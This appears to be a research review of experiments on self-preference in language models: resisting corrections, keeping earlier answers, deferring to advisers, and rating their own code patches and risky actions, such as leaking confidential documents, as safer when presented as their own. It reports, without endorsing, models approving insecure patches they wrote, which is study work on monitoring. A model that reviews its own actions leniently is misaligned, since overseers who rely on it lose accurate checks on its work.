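In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist a good correction to text they had written themselves. They used requests with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a model's draft broke a requirement, the researchers looked for a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another requirement. The program confirmed both the fault and the fix, so no model had to judge whether the edit was an improvement.

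The model that had written the draft then decided whether to accept the edit, in the same conversation and with the draft in its own turn. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the text was described only as a draft response. The measure is the difference in how often they rejected the edit:

*G* = (rejection rate of the author) − (rejection rate of the other model)

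A model that defended its own writing would have a positive *G*. Across 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote a draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. This gives a *G* of −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7. In an earlier pilot with two of the models and 27 drafts, the writers and the other models both accepted 84.0% of the edits.

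The comparison would be cleaner if each model had judged its own draft in both conditions. The models that wrote the drafts had similar rejection rates in all four families, between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the rates of the models they were compared with ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Differences in the other model's strictness therefore explain most of the variation in *G* and could hide a small preference for a model's own text. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

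In the first pilot, the researchers tested a stated label instead of real authorship. They told two models that a draft was either the model's own or another AI model's, then asked them to judge edits to it. The models accepted 44.3% of the edits when the draft was labeled as their own and 43.5% when it was labeled as another model's. However, this pilot used only 11 drafts, and the models rejected many edits because another suggested edit already fixed the same problem.

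In the main test, authors gave 39 reasons for rejecting good edits. GPT-4o mini, itself one of the four authors, classified 38 of them as practical objections, for example that adding a name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme, and one as a preference for the original. These explanations may not reveal why the authors rejected the edits, but the low rejection rate is evidence against strong resistance to good edits.

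The task was also easier than the one in Tsui's experiment, because the model only had to accept a correction, not find the error. A model can therefore fail to correct an error in its own turn and still accept a fix when someone offers one. The requirements were simple enough for a program to check, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open judgement, such as a rating of the model's own past actions.

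## Keeping or changing an earlier answer

Guey and Bougault offered models only edits that fixed a real fault. In ordinary use, a model often has to weigh its earlier answer against advice that may be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, studied this with a two-turn task in which they could show or hide the model's first answer.

### A first answer, shown or hidden

On each trial, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%, which kept the main test model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, at about 75% correct. They also recorded the probability Gemma gave each option, rescaled to match how often it was right.

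The model then received the question again, followed by its first answer and a new user message. The message described another language model, gave its accuracy (from 50% to 100%) and reported its answer. The researchers invented this adviser and made its answer agree with the first one, contradict it or read "xx". In half of the conditions, they replaced the tested model's own answer with "xx" and told the model they had done so. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

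When researchers hide a model's first answer, the model has to work out an answer again. The same experiment isn't possible with people, because they remember what they chose.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When the adviser's answer read "xx", Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21, although this gave the model no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues describe this effect as choice-supportive bias.

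Three other models showed the same bias. The table gives the share of trials in which each model changed its answer after the adviser contradicted it, and the difference between hidden and visible answers across all types of advice.

| Model | Contradicted, first answer hidden | Contradicted, first answer visible | Difference over all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
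| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

GPT-4o usually changed its answer when the adviser disagreed, even when it could see that answer. Without advice, however, it changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The model evidently could not use the advice, and the researchers did not analyze its results further.

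Some of the changes to hidden answers are due to chance, because the models drew their answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities they gave each option. A model that picks one of two options 80% of the time will give a different answer on 32% of repeated questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if its probabilities stay the same. Showing the model its first answer largely prevents these chance changes, but showing it another speaker's answer in the same place might do so too. Comparing visible with hidden answers therefore cannot show by itself that authorship matters.

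### Copying and other simple explanations

Gemma might have repeated its first answer without processing the question again, since models tend to copy earlier text. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma pick the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers, a task it always got right. In one condition, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right answers, so it was not simply copying the earlier answer.

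This control is less informative about the latitude questions, because a model with low confidence in a city's latitude may still copy the text in front of it, even if it departs from that text when its confidence in the right answer is high. Gemma also left about a quarter of the wrong answers unchanged on a trivial task, although misleading advice may explain some of those.

Another possibility is that models keep a visible answer because they rely more on the context than on facts recalled from training, such as a city's latitude. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

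### Crediting the answer to another model

In the most important control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, as Gemma changed 33.2% of answers when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. They conclude that a model is biased towards an earlier answer only if the answer is its own.

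How much this shows depends on which cue the researchers changed. The supplement prints the new prompt and marks the changes, which are all in the second user message. That message attributes the answer "above" to another model, and nothing indicates that the researchers moved the answer out of the assistant's turn. The control therefore seems to have changed only who the prompt said wrote the answer. Gemma had still written it, and it apparently still appeared in the assistant's turn.

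If so, the result is hard to explain by general coherence pressure, because the same answer appeared in the same place, and Gemma was less likely to change it only when Gemma took it to be its own. A habit tied to the assistant's role tag cannot explain the result either, since the tag did not change. Self-directed consistency predicts the result, provided that this consistency depends on what a model is told about authorship.

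The new message changed the author of the answer, but it also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. On a question with two options, an answer from a source of unknown accuracy deserves little weight, whereas Gemma had some reason to think its own answer was better than a guess. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. A model that used answers this way would rely more on its own answer than on another model's answer of unknown accuracy, even if it had no bias toward its own words. A fairer comparison would describe the other model as 75% accurate, like Gemma.

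*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers placed in a user's message. It tested six open-weight models on three benchmarks, using three ways of asking how sure a model is. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers, which the paper calls an ownership bias. General coherence pressure would not produce this gap.

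The gap might arise because a model trusts its own answers more or because it doubts the user's. Models' confidence matched accuracy better when their answers were presented as the user's before they were asked for their confidence, which might suggest that they trust their own answers too much. But instruction tuning had already made the models overconfident, and anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence is likely to improve the match.

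### How far advice should move an answer

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model gives its own answer, B, a probability of 0.8, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. If B is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing A. If A is right, the adviser had a 70% chance of choosing it. The new probability of B is:

*P*(B right | adviser chose A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

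The ideal reasoner loses some confidence but keeps its answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem. In the example, a shift of that size would lower the probability of B from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to A. The ratio is an average over many levels of confidence and accuracy, so the shift in such a case may differ. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

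Gemma's switching threshold shows the same excess. An ideal reasoner changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so it ignores an adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options. With such an adviser, Gemma still switched more than half the time when its confidence was below about 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%.

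These calculations assume that the two models make their mistakes independently. But the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset, which might suggest that they share some mistakes. If they do, then when they disagree, the more reliable model deserves even more trust than the formula gives it, so a confident Gemma should have moved even less in response to the advice.

Choice-supportive bias raises a model's confidence in its earlier answer, while overreaction to contradiction lowers it. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 below the ideal when the answer was hidden, but 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. In GPT-4o, the overreaction was stronger than the bias, and the model's confidence was still 0.25 too low when the answer was visible. Removing only the choice-supportive bias could therefore make a model worse at resisting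 bad advice.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught models to defer. But simple deference would also exaggerate the effect of agreement, and the researchers found little sign of that.

### An earlier answer and a different question

A model that repeats its answer to the same question may just be leaving it alone. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether an answer also affects a different question about the same subject. The study covers 120 subjects, with six yes-or-no questions for each, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong placed "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn as the answer to one question, then measured how this affected the answer to another:

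*κ* = *ℓ*(second answer | first was "Yes") − *ℓ*(second answer | first was "No")

Here *ℓ* is the logarithm of the odds of answering "Yes". A *κ* of 1 means that the odds of a second "Yes" are about 2.7 times as high after a first "Yes" as after a first "No". The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the whole effect.

In all 22 open-weight models in the study, changing the first answer shifted the probability that the second answer was "Yes". The average shift was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The shift was often in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, only 19% of the question pairs had a positive *κ*.

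| Model | Pairs with positive *κ*, base version | Pairs with positive *κ*, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |

A consistent speaker can have a negative *κ*. For example, someone who has called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The base models' preference for matching answers may partly come from a tendency to repeat the last word, which would make them look consistent even when the questions call for different answers. *κ* measures how strongly an earlier answer influences a later one, and a coherent speaker's earlier answers would sometimes favor a matching answer and sometimes a different one.

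Armstrong also looked inside the models and found that the difference between a model's internal states after "Yes" and after "No" pointed in a similar direction for every topic. Averaging this difference over questions gives a single direction, *u*. Replacing each state *h* with *h* − ((*h*·*u*) − *m*)*u* sets its value along *u* to a fixed average, *m*. When Armstrong applied this edit across a band of layers, at most 17% of the influence remained in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% of it in the instruction-tuned models.

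Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, a stronger name than the evidence supports. In the main experiments, another speaker never gives the first answer, so they cannot show that the influence depends on who gave it. The direction may also represent something broader than a commitment. In two Qwen3 models, even a gentler version of the edit, which skipped the first token of the conversation, reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own. In those models, at least, the direction also represents a general inclination to say yes or no.

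Changing the instruction can reverse the effect. In most tests, Armstrong told the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. With that instruction, *κ* was positive for 12% of the pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B. When the instruction described a helpful assistant instead, the share rose to 81%.

### A label that weakens an earlier answer

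Telling a model that it wrote an argument for a different answer can also make it abandon its earlier one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?* with 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In one session, they told a model to argue for a wrong option in one to ten sentences. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

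One version introduced the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice. The other added a note that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session" when the model was asked the same question. The argument was the same in both. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model gave up (differences are calculated from unrounded figures).

| Model | No author given | Credited to the model | Difference in points |
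|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

The note made every model give up more correct answers, by 7.1 points on average, although Llama-3.1-8B had almost no room to get worse. This result and Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's own answer resists change could both be explained if models give more weight to text labeled as their own. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the label would help protect the model's answer. Here the model has to reconcile the answer it has just given with an argument also credited to it, and the label on the argument would make the model more likely to give up its answer.

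Another explanation is that the note made the model doubt its answer. The note implied that the model had reasoned its way to a different option when asked the same question before, although the researchers had actually ordered it to defend that option. A person who learned that they had once argued for a different answer would have good reason to be less sure, even if they didn't favour the old argument for being their own. The experiment also didn't test crediting the argument to another named model, so naming any author might have had a similar effect.

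When the researchers did not label who had written an argument, its true origin made little difference on average. Each model read ten-sentence arguments by the other six models and arguments of the same length that it had written itself. The models gave up 48.6% of their correct answers after reading the others' arguments and 50.2% after reading their own. The direction of the difference varied by model. Qwen3.5-4B yielded more to its own arguments (71.9% against 61.7%), and Llama-3.3-70B yielded more to those of others (83.3% against 79.3%).

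The quality of the arguments probably explains some of these differences. The models that were hardest to move, including GPT-5.1, also wrote the most persuasive arguments, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the least persuasive ones. GPT-5.1 would then find its own arguments stronger than most others even if it could not recognise them as its own. The identity of the reader accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often models switched, and the identity of the writer accounted for 12.0%.

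How often models abandoned a correct answer also depended on the subject. Averaged over models and labels, the rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, where a wrong option is easier to defend. A model that can check an answer itself has less reason to rely on who wrote the argument.

### Own and peer answers in a debate

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model debate a question, hoping they will correct one another. Each copy, or agent, gives an answer, reads the answers of others and revises its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured whether agents weigh an answer differently when the prompt identifies it as their own. In the main experiment, five copies of a model debated, and each saw one peer's answer.

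Among cases in which an agent and its peer had disagreed, conformity is the share in which the agent adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two need not add up to 1, because the agent may pick a third answer.

A high conformity does not prove that an agent defers to others, since it may have had doubts about its first answer. To separate the two causes, Choi and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs as an amount of support, *α*, for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total support. After each round, its own last answer gains support *w*(self), and the peer's answer gains *w*(peer). This gives:

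Conformity − obstinacy = [*α*(peer's answer) − *α*(own answer) + *w*(peer) − *w*(self)] / total support

In this formula, *α* is the support before the round, and the total is the support after it. Suppose an agent has 3 units of support for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If each answer gains 1 unit, the agent keeps its own with probability 4/7, or 57%. If the peer's answer gains 3 units instead of 1, the agent adopts it with probability 5/9, or 56%. The two cases start from the same beliefs and differ only in the weight attached to the peer.

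The researchers estimated this part by running the debate again without saying which answer was whose. An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own must give both the same weight, so the two *w* terms cancel. Subtracting the anonymous result from the original leaves (*w*(peer) − *w*(self)) / total support, which they call the identity bias coefficient. It is positive if an agent favours its peer and negative if it favours itself.

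| Model | Graduate-level science | Medicine | Sentence completion | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The agents leaned towards their peers in 18 of the 20 cases. This design isolates the stated label unusually well, because both answers appeared in the same message and came from copies of the same model, so the agents could not distinguish them by role placement or style.

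For the same reason, conformity and obstinacy should be equal in the anonymous debates, apart from chance. They differed by less than 0.1 in 17 of the 20 cases, but by as much as 0.157 in two. These differences give an idea of how noisy the individual figures are. The larger values for the Qwen models are well outside that range, but neither of Mistral's negative values is.

Besides the labels, the anonymous prompt changed the order of the answers and the instruction. In the original debates, the agent's own answer always came first, and the agent then had to give a new response "Based on the following other agents' opinions". This wording encourages an agent to follow its peer. The anonymous prompt listed the two answers in random order, with an instruction to consider both. Part of the apparent deference may therefore come from the order of the answers or the instruction.

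Removing the labels helped agents more than it harmed them. In medical debates between copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the rate at which agents gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they replaced a wrong answer after reading a right one fell by only 14.9%. The coefficient generally grew in a second round of debate, when the agents responded to answers that the first round had already influenced. It shrank when the researchers gave the agents different characters, such as a doctor and a mathematician, but stayed positive.

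### The user's word against the assistant's

In studies where models keep their earlier answers, the model has often written a long solution and the user replies with a brief objection. A model that simply followed the more detailed text would therefore keep its own answer. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes this imbalance. In its conversations, the user and the assistant take turns assigning numbers to letters or colours to objects, with different values for the same items. The user then asks for the value of one item.

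Each side had the last word equally often, which prevents a preference for recent text from looking like a preference for one speaker. The bias score is:

(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (answers matching either)

A score of 1 means a model always follows the user, and a score of −1 means it always follows its own turn. If it follows the user 90 times in 100, the score is 0.8.

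Pan and colleagues tested 52 models, half of them commercial and half open-weight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the user, with scores close to 0.8. Most instruction-tuned open models also strongly favoured the user, while base models and models trained to reason scored near zero. Among newer commercial models, the Claude 4 and GPT-5 series showed little or no bias. The pattern persisted in the open models when the researchers replaced the bare assignments with everyday claims, such as the number of chairs in a library.

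Base models gave the two speakers about equal weight, as general coherence pressure predicts. Instruction-tuned models gave the user more weight than the assistant, the opposite of what self-directed consistency predicts. Neither result rules out attachment to an earlier answer in other settings. When a user states that a letter stands for a certain number, the user is arguably entitled to decide, and a helpful assistant should accept the new value. An assistant that has worked out a city's latitude has no such reason to accept a different value from the user. The assistant's assignments were also prefilled, so the model had no reasoning behind them to defend.

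Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, to find out which kind of training creates the bias. Training on human preferences increased the bias towards the user, while training on worked reasoning reduced it. Preference data tends to reward replies that please the user, which could teach a model to give more weight to user messages in general. The reasoning data consists mainly of science and mathematics problems, where the answer does not depend on who proposed it.

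The researchers also strengthened or reversed the bias through training, using a few thousand of the same conflicting conversations about arbitrary letters and colours as preference data. They marked the user's value as the better answer to strengthen the bias, and the assistant's value to reverse it. Both changes carried over to debates on philosophy and public policy, in which the user and the assistant had defended opposing views and the model had to give a final opinion.

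## Rating an action as one's own or as someone else's

A coding agent reviewing its own patch (a proposed change to a program) has to judge a single piece of text, rather than weigh a user's claim against its own. Khullar and colleagues studied this kind of judgement by showing models the same action in different parts of a transcript and asking them to rate it each time. Models often rated the action as more correct, or less risky, when the transcript presented it as their own, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

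### Three ways to present an action

The experiments use three formats:

- **Fresh context:** a user message in a new conversation contains the action, introduced for example as "a proposed code patch", and asks for a rating. This is the baseline.
- **Previous turn:** the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and a new user message asks the model to rate it.
- **Same turn:** the user asks the model to carry out the task and rate the result, and the model does both in one reply.

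The bias for an action *i* is the difference between two ratings out of 10:

Δ(*i*) = *r*(self-attributed, *i*) − *r*(fresh context, *i*)

If a model rates a patch 4 for correctness in a fresh context and 7 when the patch is in its previous turn, the difference, Δ, is +3. When the rating is for risk, leniency means a lower score, so Δ is negative.

Khullar and colleagues used each format with both on-policy and off-policy actions where they could. They say they tested ten models but name eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest models date from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

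| Task | What the models rated | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software issues | The tested models |
| Code risk | Insecure patches, rated for risk or considered for approval | The tested models |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | Not the tested models |
| Company email | Actions of an assistant that can leak confidential documents | The tested models |
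| Essays and stories | The harmfulness of texts about ethical dilemmas | The tested models in some tests, others in the rest |
| Multiple choice | The options for 1,200 science and maths questions, 600 ethics questions and 1,000 questions with no right answer | The researchers supplied the options, and the model chose one |

The code correctness task has the most objective standard, because each software issue comes with tests that a patch either passes or fails. The researchers chose issues that an older model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that there would be many faulty patches to judge. In the code risk task, they kept only patches that contained a security flaw, so a lenient rating is always a mistake.

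### Telling good patches from bad

A reviewer can be generous and still useful, provided that good work gets higher ratings than bad work. Khullar and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random, with ratings *r*⁺ and *r*⁻. Then:

AUROC = *P*(*r*⁺ > *r*⁻) + ½ *P*(*r*⁺ = *r*⁻)

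It is the probability that the good patch has the higher rating, counting a tie as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own code:

| Format | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. This rose to 8% when the patch was in its previous turn and 11% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. GPT-5 could evidently recognize most of the faulty patches, because it gave them low ratings in a new conversation.

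The bias raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones. A uniform increase would have left the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the ratings would stay the same. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a correct patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, the effect is just as harmful in a review, which is meant to catch faulty patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the transcript presented it as their own.

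Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that this happened because the software removes the reasoning from the transcript afterwards, so the model reads a reply without the thoughts that led to it, which makes the reply slightly off-policy.

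### Risky actions on a computer

Some individual ratings changed from one end of the scale to the other. In the company email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

Random variation would produce some reversals in both directions, so the imbalance matters more than the existence of extreme cases. However, the choice of cases may explain some of the imbalance. Most leaks of confidential documents should start with a high risk rating, so many ratings can drop to 0 and few can rise from it.

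*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports mean risk ratings for 65 high-risk situations, such as clicking a link in a phishing email. The mean was 82 out of 100 in a fresh context and 61 when the action was in the model's previous turn. The drop was smaller in the same-turn format, at 15.6 points, but that format had the larger effect on GPT-5's ratings of its own code.

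These actions were off-policy, so the drop cannot depend on a model recognising something it had really done. The drop may have occurred partly because the fresh-context question concerned an action the model might take, while the other formats concerned one that had apparently already happened. A link can look less dangerous once someone has clicked it and nothing bad has followed. The researchers also left out cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. If the models would have rated the action severely in those cases, leaving them out made the average shift look larger.

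Off-policy results elsewhere were weaker. In the earlier version's test of open questions, placing an answer in a model's own turn raised the model's rating of its correctness in 34.1% of cases, lowered it in 15.9% and left it unchanged in half.

The essay results are hard to interpret. Khullar and colleagues write that models rated essays as less harmful when the transcript attributed the essays to the models themselves. But in their ranking of ten models, seven have negative scores, from −0.15 to −2.42, which they label as self-critical. The text and the ranking would agree if the scores were simply changes in the harmfulness rating. Negative scores would then mean leniency, and the labels would be reversed.

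### The same format with another model's work

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model is lenient towards anything that appears in the assistant's turn, regardless of who wrote it, by having models rate their own and one another's work in each format. The largest differences in ratings between formats were mostly in models' ratings of their own work. This was true of code correctness, code risk and stories about ethical dilemmas, although some models also favoured other models' work when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

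The difference in tone between the two prompts does not seem to fully explain the basic result. "Here is a proposed code patch" may sound more like an invitation to find fault than "Now rate the above patch", but that is true whoever wrote the patch. If tone explained the gap in ratings, the gap would be equally large for other models' patches, and it was usually much smaller.

The AUROC figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated them. But this comparison also changes the rater, so Claude might simply be less sensitive to the format. The paper also says that researchers cannot put another model's work into the same-turn format for reasoning models. It is therefore unclear how they obtained Claude's same-turn figure, which makes the previous-turn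 figures the safer comparison.

Khullar and colleagues compared formats. In an online discussion of their paper, Gabriel Wu, who works on AI alignment, asked whether models also rate their own work more leniently than other models' work when the format stays the same. Comparing the ratings directly would be misleading, because some raters are stricter than others and some models write worse code. Wu suggested comparing pairs of models in a way that removes both differences.

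Suppose the suspicion that model A assigns to model B's work is the sum of A's strictness, *s*(A), and the badness of B's work, *b*(B), minus a discount *f*(A) if A is rating itself. For two models, the averages are:

Rating each other: ½[*s*(1) + *b*(2) + *s*(2) + *b*(1)]

Rating themselves: ½[*s*(1) + *b*(1) − *f*(1) + *s*(2) + *b*(2) − *f*(2)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½[*f*(1) + *f*(2)], the average discount the models give themselves. Strictness and quality cancel as long as their effects on the ratings are additive. They might not be if, for example, one model is especially good at spotting another's typical mistakes.

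The researchers replied with the full grid of ratings in each format. In a fresh context, models showed little systematic leniency towards their own work. They were lenient when the work was in the assistant's turn. Wu took the previous-turn grid as a clear yes to the question. If the bias came merely from models liking their own style, they should also have rated their own code highly in a user's message, and they mostly did not.

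Wu also found it odd that almost all the other models in the grids seemed to rate GPT-5's code lower than code by GPT-5-nano, a smaller and weaker model. Wu wondered whether the tasks were too easy to separate the two or the ratings were poor measures of quality. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 is evidence against the second explanation, but that figure covers only one rater and one writer.

### Telling the model who wrote it

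Khullar and colleagues also tested whether stated authorship affects a model's risk ratings. They showed models insecure patches, each in a fresh context, with an introduction that said the model had written the patch, credited another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings were typically within 0.5 points of one another across the three introductions, on a 10-point scale. Ratings fell by much more when the patch was really the model's own and appeared in its assistant turn.

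The researchers conclude that the bias comes from implicit authorship, the impression of who wrote something that the transcript's structure gives, and hardly at all from explicit statements. This seems right for a fresh context, where the user's word is the only evidence that the model did the work. Labels can have larger effects when the question is different. For example, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that a label made models abandon correct answers more often, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about a generic agent.

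Khullar and colleagues' result appears to conflict with the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model was no longer reluctant to change its first answer once that answer was credited to another model. But Khullar and colleagues added a claim of authorship to text in a user's message, while Kumaran and colleagues apparently denied the model's authorship of text that was still in the assistant's turn. A label could fail to create a bias in a user's message and still remove one in the assistant's turn.

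This possibility also affects the grid of raters and writers. The main text describes the formats as the same for every writer, but the appendix says that in the cross-model tests the researchers told the rater that a different model had generated the output. If they did so in the previous-turn format, the rater in the off-diagonal cells saw the patch in an assistant turn but was told that another model had written it. That label may have reduced the bias, which would make the grid weaker evidence that true origin matters. A clean test would give every rater the same prompt, with no label, and change only the patch.

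### Choosing an option and rating it again

In the multiple-choice test, the model rates every option before and after picking one. To control for anchoring, the researchers also prefill options that the model did not choose. The relevant quantity is a difference between two rises:

Self-favouring = (rise for the model's real choice) − (average rise for other options shown as its choice)

Suppose a model raises its rating of B from 6 to 8 after choosing it. The researchers then make C appear to be the model's answer, and the model's rating of C rises from 3 to 4.5. Anchoring would account for 1.5 points of B's 2-point gain, and the remaining half point would be specific to the real choice. If C had also gained 2 points, none of B's gain could be attributed to self-favouring.

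Khullar and colleagues report in *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* that models favoured the options they had selected, on both correctness and harmfulness. When models chose and rated in the same turn, correctness ratings of the chosen options became more favourable in 65.0% of cases and less favourable in 29.9%. For harmfulness, the shares were 70.4% and 21.9%. The shares were much closer, at 48.0% and 40.8%, when the model rated the options in a later turn. These shares compare an option's new rating with its first, so they include any effect of anchoring.

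A model might also have learned something by working out its answer, which would make a higher rating reasonable. But models also became highly confident in their choices on the 1,000 questions with no right answer, where working out an answer could not have shown that any option was correct.

Psychologists have long used the same sequence of rating, choosing and rating again to study how choices change people's preferences. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains another problem with this method, which Chen and Risen identified. Someone who slightly prefers one music CD to another may give both a 6, because ratings vary from one occasion to the next. They then choose the CD they prefer and later give it their more usual 7. Its rating has risen although their preference has not changed, because the choice only revealed which of the first ratings had been unusually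 low.

Model ratings can vary in the same way, and prefilling other options does not solve the problem. An option the researchers picked is not evidence of what the model prefers, so there is no reason for its rating to rise. The rating of an option the model picked could still rise, and the difference would look like self-favouring. Asking for both ratings before the choice would show how much of the increase occurs without the choice. The effect should be small if a model's ratings are stable, so it is worth measuring how stable they are.

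### What could produce the bias

Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work, but their results suggest that the bias on code requires both the assistant's turn and text that the model would produce there. Familiar style cannot fully explain the bias, because a model's code is equally familiar in a user's message. The assistant's role tag cannot fully explain it either, at least for code, because other models' patches had the same tag and gained much less. Similarly, G. and Lindsey measured entropy and found that models' predictions were most confident on their own text in the assistant role.

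This is better evidence for self-directed consistency than a difference between roles alone, but a refined version of general coherence pressure could also explain it. When a model's own patch appears in the assistant turn where the model wrote it, the patch is close to what the model would have written anyway, and a favourable rating continues the conversation smoothly. Another model's patch fits less well there, which may make the model more critical. In a user's message, neither patch has to fit with what the assistant would have done. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent itself as the author. It would help to distinguish the two explanations if the bias were measured on patches that another model wrote but that the rater finds as predictable as its own.

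The importance of the original setting may also help explain the weak results in Song's comparison of reviews in new and original sessions. The errors were planted after the work was written, so the model was not reviewing quite what it had produced in that conversation. The model found 40% of the critical errors in a new session and 32% in the original one, but it found slightly more of the major and minor errors in the original session. Song did not test these differences for significance. Guey and Bougault used genuine drafts and still found no resistance to corrections, but their models did not have to find the faults themselves.

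Developers usually test reviewing models on stored examples written by other models or people, and on such examples the self-attributed formats can look nearly as good as a fresh context. A developer who relied on that result could set the threshold for approving code too low for a model that will review its own patches. The size of this problem in practice is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used short, simple transcripts. They did not study long agent runs, or what happens when software shortens a long transcript and removes the model's exact words.

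They suspect that models recognise their own work "in some way". If so, models may not be able to report it. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed models a single piece of code and asked whether they had written it. Balanced accuracy was only 49% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models saw the code without the conversation that had produced it. A model reviewing a patch in its own earlier turn can also compare the patch with the request before it and with what it would have written in reply.

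## Whether models can tell which text they wrote

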